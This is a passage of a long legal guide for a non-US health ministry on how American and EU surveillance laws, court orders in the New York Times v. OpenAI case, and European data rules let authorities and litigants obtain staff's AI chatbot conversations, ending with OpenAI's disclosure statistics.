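All of this concerns people whom the Fourth Amendment protects. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The majority relied on the homes' location and the man's lack of voluntary ties to the United States. In 2020 the Court stated more broadly that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

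A nurse's chat may be on a server in Texas, so the facts are not identical, but it would be unwise to count on a court extending *Chatrie* to the nurse.

Foreigners are protected mostly by statutes, which Congress can change. In 2011 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 protected an Indian citizen's Hotmail messages, stored on American servers, from a company that wanted them for a lawsuit in Australia. The judges reasoned that the law covers "any person". A ministry outside the United States should care whether the Act applies to chatbots mainly because foreigners rely on such statutes, while Americans may also have the Constitution to fall back on.

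### How Section 702 selects people

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is aimed at foreigners abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit categories of intelligence and a set of procedures to a special court. If the court approves them, the government can direct American providers to help collect the intelligence for up to a year. The court does not approve individual targets.

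According to ODNI, analysts choose a person or organisation to target, then a "selector" that the target uses, such as an email address or phone number. They must write down why they believe that the user is not an American, is outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence. The information must also fall into one of the approved categories: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, the drugs trade. The Justice Department later reviews the choices of the National Security Agency (NSA).

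None of this requires suspicion of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to American foreign policy, and foreign governments are a separate category. An official who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft the ministry's position on drug prices before talks with Washington could be a lawful target, and the official's sign-up email address would be a natural selector. A nurse in a rural clinic is a much less likely target, but targeting a doctor would expose any patient details in the doctor's chats.

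ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024. A target can be an organisation, so the number of people is uncertain. Only 557 foreigners were targets in 2025 under the older parts of the same law, which require the court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Neither number shows how many targets used AI services or whether the agencies asked for chats.

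Foreigners have some safeguards. The court can limit or end the programme, and a 2022 presidential order requires agencies to protect personal information regardless of nationality. There is also a special review body for complaints, but only people in "qualifying" countries can use it, so the official should check whether the ministry's country qualifies.

### An expired law that still works

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because Congress let existing authorisations run until their own expiry dates. The court approved the latest ones on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, so they last until March 2027. Providers still have to obey. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses. Michigan Public (2026)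 reports a fine of $250,000 a day for refusal. In 2008, Yahoo argued that it no longer had to comply because an earlier law had lapsed, but the court ordered it to do so.

By early December Congress had not renewed the law. Members of both parties wanted to restore it before the new Congress takes over in January, and Republican senator Mike Rounds described a strategy of attaching it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has argued against waiting because a later version would be "very different" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

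That dispute is about Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with a foreigner's. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that even the reformers' version would let agencies search a foreigner's data without a warrant. A ministry outside the United States has little to gain from the outcome unless Congress lets the power lapse completely.

If that happens, the government would generally need an individual order for each target after March 2027, and the court would have to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. That would be a real change for most foreigners, but it would help a ministry less, because a foreign government is itself a foreign power under the law. Two senior Republican senators have also asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The official should plan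 on surveillance continuing and check the legal position again in March.

### The American case for the CLOUD Act

The US government defends the CLOUD Act as a tool for criminal cases, separate from Section 702. Congress found that quick access to providers' data is essential for fighting serious crime, including terrorism, and that investigators could not always get data stored abroad. Its findings, printed in the U.S. Code under *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), also recommend agreements between governments that "share a common commitment to the rule of law".

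The Justice Department's 2019 paper also defends the Act on legal grounds. To read content, American investigators must show probable cause, identify what they want and get an independent judge's approval. The Act also gave courts no power over companies that they could not already reach. The ChatGPT case shows why prosecutors value the law, since the agents were investigating a serious crime with only a username to go on.

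Much of this is persuasive. Many countries let police read stored messages with less evidence than probable cause requires, and some do not require a judge's approval. A Paraguayan whose chats come up in an American fraud case may have better procedural protection than in a case at home.

But some demands, such as subpoenas, do not need a judge's approval, and a subpoena for a name and internet address can be enough to identify the author of an anonymous chat. When a judge considers a warrant, usually only the government is present, and the user's country has no say. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposed the Act in 2018 because it allowed American police to obtain data anywhere without following foreign privacy rules. This objection is to how far American jurisdiction already reached, so it applies even if the Act created no new jurisdiction.

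A smaller state's strongest complaint is that the law is one-sided. An American prosecutor with a warrant can get a Paraguayan's chats from OpenAI, wherever they are stored, but a Paraguayan prosecutor with a local warrant usually has to go through mutual legal assistance, because the same Act restricts what OpenAI may give a foreign government. The US offers executive agreements that let another country's authorities send their orders directly to American providers, but only to governments that meet American conditions.

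## Checking what a US civil lawsuit can demand

Private parties can get chats through American courts too. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Neither side needs a warrant or suspicion of a crime, but under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge usually steps in only when the sides disagree.

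Many such demands concern one person's account. Suppose an American drug supplier sues a former sales agent in Paraguay and wants to know what the agent told ChatGPT about the supplier's prices. The supplier can demand the chats from the agent or send OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas from two California courts, and from courts in other states once a California court has endorsed them. It notifies the user first where it legally can, and it may object if the supplier has not tried to get the chats from the agent. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so if it covers chatbots, OpenAI could give the supplier account data but would need the agent's consent to hand over the chats.

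A far larger handover took place in a case where OpenAI itself was the defendant.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated the articles to users. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs, the stored prompts and answers, to find out how often it repeated their work.

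Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some logs, mostly because users had deleted a chat or used temporary chat. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop it. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. But she was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the evidence, and she asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world provide for deletion.

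The publishers tried again and succeeded on 13 May 2025. Wang's two-page *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user's request or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required deletion. It made no exception for any country. If one of the ministry's nurses deleted a patient's details from a free account on 1 June, OpenAI had to keep its copy.

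Some products were exempt from this order, and more were exempt from the later order to hand over a sample of chats.

| OpenAI product | Order to keep deleted chats | Sample of 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Exempt |
| API, which connects OpenAI's models to other software | Covered | Exempt |
| API with zero data retention | Exempt | Exempt |
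| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |

Zero data retention was exempt because OpenAI does not store prompts or answers under that arrangement, so it had nothing to keep. The reason for exempting Enterprise, the version for large organisations, is less clear. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports only that Wang confirmed the exemption at a hearing on 27 May. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in a later request for penalties against OpenAI that the company told them it did not have possession, custody or control of Enterprise logs.

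The CLOUD Act uses the same phrase, but a ministry should not assume that Enterprise chats are also beyond American warrants. OpenAI holds deleted Enterprise chats on its own systems for up to 30 days. And a company's arguments about its logs in a copyright case do not bind a judge who is considering a warrant.

### The exemption for Europe

The order lasted four and a half months. In October 2025 the two sides submitted an agreement, called a stipulation, to the judge for approval. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from requests "originating from within the European Economic Area, Switzerland, or the United Kingdom".

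So OpenAI no longer had to keep a chat that a nurse in Lyon deleted on 1 June, but it had to keep the one that the ministry's nurse deleted the same day. The agreement sets no date for releasing the stored chats. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it would not give them to the Times or the court "at this time".

The exemption depends on where a request came from, not on the user's nationality or the company named in the contract. If a Paraguayan doctor used ChatGPT at a conference in Madrid, that chat was exempt, while a Spanish diplomat's chats from Asunción were not.

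There was also an exception for accounts linked to almost 90 websites that the publishers had listed. OpenAI agreed to keep these accounts' future logs, wherever the users were. The list includes Nigeria's Naija News, India's Deccan Herald, a site with a South Korean address and several with Spanish and British addresses. The parties did not explain how the publishers chose the sites, but the publishers may have suspected the sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite news. OpenAI probably matched accounts by email address. If so, a Deccan Herald reporter who used a work address could not be sure that deleting a chat about a confidential source would erase it.

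### What privacy law did for Europeans

The parties gave no reasons for the geographic exemption either, but privacy law is the most likely explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law. The exemption cannot be explained by which company users contract with, because British users are customers of the San Francisco company and were still exempt. This suggests that a smaller state can get this kind of treatment without having a local subsidiary to regulate.

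Europe's right to deletion may not fully explain why the publishers gave up the European chats. Brazil's data protection law also includes a right to deletion, yet Brazilians' chats stayed in storage. European regulators' record of large fines may have mattered more than the wording of the law. The publishers may also not have needed the European chats. OpenAI's June 2025 draft plan for testing whether deleted chats contained more evidence than the rest, *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), covered only users whom OpenAI believed to be in the United States.

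European law also did not stop the original order. OpenAI had to keep Europeans' deleted chats from May to September, and no judge ruled that the GDPR took priority. The chats were released from the order because two private parties agreed to it, and an opponent with more interest in European users might have refused. A ministry drafting a privacy law can expect it to give providers an argument in an American court, but the judge may reject it.

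### The 20 million chats

The publishers got a sample of ordinary chats that OpenAI still had on file, but not the deleted chats. According to OpenAI's June draft, Wang had told the parties that she was "absolutely not" interested in ordering OpenAI to hand those over.

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. They still insisted on receiving all 20 million, and in November Wang agreed.

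OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Stein wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He pointed to three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the chats could be used.

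National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the rest of the reasoning. OpenAI had relied on an insider-trading case in which an appeals court refused to give a regulator thousands of wiretapped calls before the irrelevant ones were filtered out. Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, whereas the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal. Chats unrelated to the publishers could also matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. No precedent required the judge to choose the least burdensome method.

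The point about voluntary disclosure resembles the bank-records doctrine, which the Supreme Court declined to extend to location data in *Chatrie* five months later. But *Chatrie* limits police searches, so it does not directly help users whose chats a private litigant wants.

The argument about relevance is stronger than it first looks, because OpenAI's main evidence from the sample is now a rate. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' work in the 20 million chats, or 0.00012%. The publishers could not have checked that figure properly if OpenAI had chosen the search terms and shown them only the results. Still, establishing it gave strangers' lawyers access to millions of private conversations. The sample also went to the authors' lawyers, and OpenAI (2025) said the users "have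 no role or stake in this case".

### Whether the sample left out any region

The sample probably included chats from European users. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The company names the business products it left out but mentions no excluded country. In its first appeal, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "anyone in the world" who had used ChatGPT in recent years might be affected. OpenAI had an interest in making the intrusion sound large, but it also had good reason to tell European users if their chats were excluded. The exemption for Europeans apparently covered only chats that were not about to be handed over.

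In a random sample, a country that accounts for 0.1% of ChatGPT use would have about 20,000 chats. Removing names may protect people there less than it protects Americans. A prompt about a rare disease in a named town may point to one family. OpenAI points out in its appeal that the internet company AOL published the supposedly anonymous searches of 650,000 users in 2006, and that two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

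Thorough redaction also makes logs less useful as evidence. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang calculated as over a thousand per chat. She called the data unusable, and in January OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions.

### The case since January 2026

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had collected them before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The order, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), requires OpenAI to remove identifying details but makes no exception for any region. The two sides were to negotiate privacy protections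 in a confidential settlement conference.

In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after they sued, and continued to delete some after the May 2025 order. This is one side's account, and the public version blacks out much of the supporting testimony. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that the company complied with the order to hand over the sample, but that is separate from whether it deleted other chats. If the publishers are right, users could not rely on OpenAI to delete their chats or to keep them.

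Both sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that they were still waiting on 2 November. Other providers have faced similar demands. Anthropic produced five million users' conversations in a suit by music publishers, and OpenAI says Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

### What to check in the ministry's contracts

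The nurses' free accounts are the most exposed, and the ministry has no contract with OpenAI that would let it object. The official should find out which staff use consumer accounts for work and move them to a product whose terms the ministry can negotiate. Choosing a business product is not enough, since the order to keep deleted chats covered ChatGPT Team.

The head office should ask its cloud supplier what data it stores after the model answers, including any logs for detecting abuse. The supplier's promise to delete data probably has an exception for legal duties, as OpenAI's does. A court order can suspend deletion, but it cannot recover records the supplier never made. The step on choosing AI services explains how to arrange for the supplier not to make such records.

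The contract should also require the supplier to tell the ministry promptly, unless the law forbids it, when a court stops deletion of the ministry's records or demands them. OpenAI published its explanation of the May 2025 order on 5 June, more than three weeks later. National Law Review advises customers to agree in advance how a vendor would remove identifying details and control access if a court compelled it to produce logs. The ministry could also ask the supplier to seek any exemption for the ministry's users that it seeks for Europeans. A large provider may well refuse, but the request would take little effort.

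The last check is on contracts unrelated to AI. If the ministry has agreed to settle disputes with a drug supplier in a New York court, the supplier could demand relevant chats from the ministry itself. Those could include chats with the hospital's local model, because the ministry would be producing its own records.

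## Checking what EU authorities can demand

The official's next column is for the European Union. The nurses live outside Europe and use an American chatbot, but EU law imposes duties on any company that serves people in the Union, and almost every large AI provider does. Courts and prosecutors can demand chats in criminal cases, and regulators can demand information about how a provider works. EU law also limits what providers may give to foreign authorities, including the ministry's own prosecutors.

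### Who can issue a European Production Order

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026. It created the European Production Order, which lets a judge in France demand data directly from a provider's office in Ireland. Previously, the request usually went through the Irish authorities and could take up to 120 days, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* (2026).

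The European Preservation Order, a companion to the Production Order, requires a provider to keep data for 60 days, or 90 with an extension, while the authority prepares a demand for it. The rules for a Production Order depend on the type of data requested.

| Data | Who must issue or approve the order | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, such as name, address and payment details | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
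| IP addresses and times, if the only aim is to identify a user | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Traffic data, such as login times and device location | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others |
| Chat content | A judge | Same as for traffic data |

The "others" are terrorism offences and certain payment fraud, child abuse and hacking offences committed by computer. The three-year threshold is lower than it sounds because it refers to the longest sentence the law allows. Simple theft meets it in both France, where the maximum is three years, and Germany, where it is five.

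Police can draft an order, but a judge or prosecutor has to approve it. In an emergency, police can demand subscriber data first and get approval within 48 hours, but a judge must always approve an order for chat content beforehand.

Every order must be necessary and proportionate, and must concern an offence that has already taken place. The authority can only order data that it could also get in a similar domestic case, so the standard of suspicion varies between member states.

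An order normally has to identify the user or account, unless its only purpose is to find out who the user is. A prosecutor who had the text of a prompt might therefore try to learn who typed it, as American agents did with the question about Sherlock Holmes, and would not need a judge's approval.

### What happens when an order arrives

Orders for user data normally go to the controller, the data protection term for the company that decides how the data is used. If a French judge wants the ChatGPT conversations of a fraud suspect in Lyon, the controller is OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. A provider with no EU office must appoint a legal representative in a member state to receive orders.

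The company has ten days to hand over the chats, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the chats are on a server in Texas, because Article 1 applies "regardless of the location of the data".

For traffic data and content, the judge must usually send a copy of the order to the authorities in the provider's country, who have ten days to refuse it, for example because it would breach press freedom or the conduct is not a crime there. But the judge can skip this step if the offence took place in the judge's own country and the suspect lives there. The Irish authorities would therefore not hear of the Lyon case unless OpenAI objected or failed to comply.

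The judge must tell the suspect about the order, but can delay doing so to protect the investigation. The suspect can then challenge it in a French court.

If the company fails to comply without a good reason, the French authorities can ask Ireland to enforce the order. Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

### Whether the Regulation covers chatbots

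The Regulation covers phone, messaging and email services, internet domain services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers online services that store or process data for users, but only if "the storage of data is a defining component of the service". The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, define a "defining component" as an essential part of the service.

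ChatGPT arguably belongs to the second kind, because it keeps conversations until users delete them, accepts files and lets people resume work they began weeks earlier. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots next to cloud services among the businesses covered. The law firm adds that the "defining part" test is unclear and that each case needs its own assessment.

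The opposite argument is that people use a chatbot for its answers and that storage is a convenience, since a temporary chat works without a history. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* places online software outside the Regulation if data storage is not an essential feature.

OpenAI may also have brought ChatGPT into the first kind of service in November 2025, when it introduced group chats, in which several people talk to each other and to the model. According to Reed Smith's *Understanding the Scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*, a messaging function is enough to qualify, even if it is secondary to the main service. A prosecutor could argue that all of ChatGPT now qualifies, and OpenAI could reply that only the group chats do.

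The ministry should assume that the Regulation covers consumer chatbots. It explicitly covers cloud computing, so it applies to the European business of the regional cloud's supplier. Zero data retention would help here too, because an order covers only data that the provider holds when it receives the order.

### Whether a user outside the Union can be the target

An order can cover only data connected with services offered in the Union. The better reading is that this excludes the clinic chats of a nurse who has never left the ministry's country. ChatGPT is offered in the Union, so on a literal reading of Article 2 a French judge could demand her chats. But recital 26 limits access to data about services "offered to the user in the Union", and judges use recitals to interpret the law, although recitals do not bind them.

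If a nurse used ChatGPT on a training course in Madrid, a judge could probably demand the chats from that trip, because the Regulation does not exempt foreign nationals or visitors. It is less clear whether the judge could also demand the rest of the account.

Article 5(8) gives the head office a safeguard of its own. When a provider stores data as part of infrastructure for a public authority, only the state where that authority is located can issue a European Production Order for that data. The ministry is outside the EU, so on the plain wording no EU state could use such an order to get the ministry's insurance claims from the cloud supplier. The safeguard would not cover the nurses' free accounts, because they are not infrastructure for the ministry. The American Stored Communications Act has no equivalent exception.

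However, the Regulation does not limit member states' domestic powers. If ministry staff used the chatbot of Mistral, a French company, French authorities could demand their chats under French law, and the limits in recital 26 and Article 5(8) would not apply. Some states have also used domestic powers against foreign companies. Belgium prosecuted Yahoo for refusing to identify users, and in 2015 its highest court upheld the conviction on the grounds that Yahoo did business in Belgium.

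### How ready the member states were

The Regulation applies directly in every EU country except Denmark, which opted out. A companion directive leaves each state to pass its own law on who receives orders for a provider, and most were late. In March 2026 the Commission began legal action against 22 of the 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* (2026). The 22, listed in Emerging Europe's *The EU's E-Evidence framework* (2026), are all the member states except Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Slovakia. They include Ireland, although it had a draft law.

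Ireland's delay matters more than most countries'. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) points out that the country stores and processes vast amounts of data as a hub for large technology companies. A French order to a company in Dublin binds the company, but Ireland would have to impose any fine under Irish law.

Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states when the Regulation took effect. Authorities had begun sending orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), although some states were still adopting their laws. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, has set up a hub that advises authorities on drafting orders.

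Member states must start counting their orders on 18 August 2026, but the Commission's first compiled report is not due until June 2028. Until then, the official will have to rely on whatever figures the providers publish.

### What data protection regulators can demand

The GDPR applies to a company outside the Union if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. It also applies to the work of a company's EU offices, wherever the data is processed and whatever the nationality of the people concerned. So if the nurses used Mistral's chatbot, they would have European privacy rights and could complain to the French regulator.

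Regulators can order a company to provide any information they need for their work, including personal data. That could mean chats, but regulators normally want to know whether the company is following the rules. Their staff are also bound by professional secrecy.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, has used its powers against AI providers more visibly than any other regulator in Europe. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and weak age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

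The Garante then fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The fine had taken 20 months to prepare, whereas the Garante's early order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks. Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no EU office. Since OpenAI set up its Irish company as controller, Ireland's regulator has taken the lead in cross-border cases.

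The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after its request, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it.

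DeepSeek did cooperate with a different Italian authority, the competition regulator, which closed a case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers may be wrong. This suggests that a foreign provider may choose to meet some demands even if it has no office in the country.

### Information requests under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act covers companies outside the Union that sell AI systems or models there. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand technical documentation and other information from makers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, and to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The requests cover the design, testing and safety of models, so they are unlikely to expose a particular user's chats.

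The Act also applies to foreign organisations that use AI if the output is used in the Union. If the hospital's local model wrote a medical summary for a patient being treated in Spain, the hospital might have duties under the Act.

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines. It covers services for people in the Union wherever the provider is established (European Union, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*). National authorities can order a provider to give them information about a named user if another law gives them that power. A hosting service must alert the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

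Chatbots do not fit easily into the Act's categories. Law professor Joris van Hoboken, quoted by PYMNTS, pointed out that the Commission could apply the rules for the largest services to ChatGPT's search function alone or to the whole product. The figures OpenAI publishes under the Act, described in its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, count users of the search function. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox all faced additional obligations (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*).

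The Commission can demand information from the largest services, inspect their offices and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It can also stop a company deleting evidence. In January 2026 it ordered the social network X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. Like the order in the New York Times case, this suspended a company's normal deletion for reasons unrelated to most of its users.

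### EU limits on answering foreign orders

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or agency's order that a company hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the Union only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article makes an exception for the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, and how much it prohibits depends on how broadly one reads that exception.

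The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidelines on foreign orders for data in June 2025. Under the guidelines, a company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending it outside the Union. A treaty can supply both. Without one, the company may rely on other provisions, but only exceptionally and case by case.

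The first test is hard to meet. A company can normally justify disclosure by a legal obligation, but the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American warrant is not enough by itself. The need to save someone's life may be enough. According to the Board, if an American parent company receives an order and asks its European subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary still has to pass both tests before it sends anything.

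Article 48 applies to every foreign government, so a prosecutor in Asunción who sends an order to OpenAI's Irish company runs into it too.

Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends similar protection to data that is not about people, such as a company's designs or a ministry's budget. Cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from getting such data if it is held in the EU and handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty applies, they can comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate and lets a court review objections. They must then provide the minimum necessary and usually tell the customer first.

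The head office would get this protection only if its supplier held the data in an EU country, and the neighbouring country is not in the EU. Even if the supplier held the data in Frankfurt, the protection would cover the ministry's budget tables but not the patients' claims, which the GDPR would govern.

### When American and European duties conflict

An order for a user's conversations can leave a provider unable to comply with both EU and American law. If the American Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, it would bar OpenAI from disclosing the content of the Lyon fraud suspect's conversations to foreign governments, though OpenAI could still hand over account data. The French judge's order demands the content within ten days. OpenAI's policy of sending non-Irish authorities to mutual legal assistance cannot override a binding EU order.

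Under the Regulation, OpenAI can file a reasoned objection within ten days, explaining which American rule forbids disclosure. It cannot object merely because the data is in the United States or because American law has no similar kind of order. If the judge wants to uphold the order, a French court must review it, and OpenAI does not have to hand over the chats in the meantime.

The court first decides whether American law applies and forbids disclosure. If it does, the court mainly weighs the interest that the American law protects and how closely the case is connected with each country. It also considers the seriousness of the crime and the penalties the company could face. In the Lyon case the suspect, the victims and the crime are all in France, so the court would have good reason to uphold the order. If it did, OpenAI would have to risk either a fine in Europe or liability in the United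 States. The EU and the US have been negotiating an executive agreement that could remove the American prohibition.

American orders can also conflict with European law. An American prosecutor investigating the same fraud could serve a warrant on OpenAI in San Francisco. If the company obeyed without a legal ground under the GDPR, it would risk a large European fine. If it refused, an American judge could hold it in contempt and, as in the New York Times case, might not accept European law as an excuse.

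European regulators have penalised companies for exposing data to American agencies. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for years of routinely sending Facebook users' data to the United States without enough protection from surveillance. But companies' lawyers know that a regulator would find it much harder to punish a company for obeying one warrant in a murder case.

Smaller states can use the European procedure too, because it applies when an order conflicts with the law of any non-EU country. The court may consult that country's authorities. If the ministry's country had a law forbidding disclosure of medical records, and that law applied to the provider, a European court would have to take it into account. Without such a law, the provider would have no conflicting law to cite.

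### How the EU's powers compare with American ones

| | European Production Order | US warrant under the Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves access to chats | A judge | A judge |
| What the authority must show | Necessity and proportionality, plus national requirements | Probable cause |
| Offences | Maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others | Any |
| Users abroad | Only data about services offered in the Union | Any user of a provider under US jurisdiction |
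| Foreign ministry's cloud data | Only the ministry's own state can issue an order | No exception |
| Telling the user | The authority must, but can delay | The provider may, unless a court forbids it |
| Conflict with foreign law | Court review for any country's law | Set procedure only for countries with an executive agreement |

On paper, the European order is narrower than the American one and takes more account of other countries' laws. But the American standard of probable cause is stricter and more uniform than anything the Regulation requires. An order from one EU state may rest on weaker evidence than an order from another, and some member states have faced serious criticism over the independence of their courts. The authorities in a provider's country can refuse an order on those grounds, but only in exceptional cases and only if they receive a copy.

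The table also leaves out intelligence agencies. The EU has no equivalent of Section 702 because each member state is responsible for its own national security. Several, including France and Germany, intercept foreigners' communications abroad. Foreigners may have stronger rights against some of these agencies than against American ones. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the German foreign intelligence service must respect the constitution's protection of private communications even when it monitors foreigners in other countries. The US Supreme Court has taken nearly the opposite view of the constitutional rights of foreigners abroad.

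For the ministry, where the companies are based matters more than these differences. American courts can act against the parent companies directly, but European authorities usually deal with a subsidiary or representative, and their power over it depends on the provider wanting to keep its European customers. The nurses' accounts are therefore much more exposed to American orders than to European ones, unless staff travel to the Union or switch to a European provider. In that case, the official should record the provider's home country in the new column and check that country's law as well as the Regulation.

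## Estimating how often chats are handed over

Once the minister knows which governments could demand the ministry's chats, she or he will want to know how often they do. The best evidence is in the transparency reports that companies publish, usually every six months, on the number of government demands they receive.

### OpenAI's figures since 2024

OpenAI counts content requests, such as warrants for prompts and answers, separately from non-content requests, such as subpoenas for a name or payment details. Content requests rose from eight in the first half of 2024 to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Non-content requests rose from 29 to 620.

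| Half-year | Content requests | Data disclosed | Accounts disclosed | Non-content requests | Data disclosed | Accounts disclosed | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 11 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 49 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 | 1 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 | 10 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 146 | – | – | 620 | – | – | 28 |

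The table leaves out the first half of 2025, and its 2026 row has only the requests received.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 62 of 75 content requests, or 83%. It may not have fought the other 13, because a request can also fail when the company finds no data. OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests, which need no court order.

Pfefferkorn (2025) predicted in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that more agencies would send demands once they learned that OpenAI complied with valid ones. The latest total at the time was 71 requests. It rose to 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026.

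### From a count to a rate

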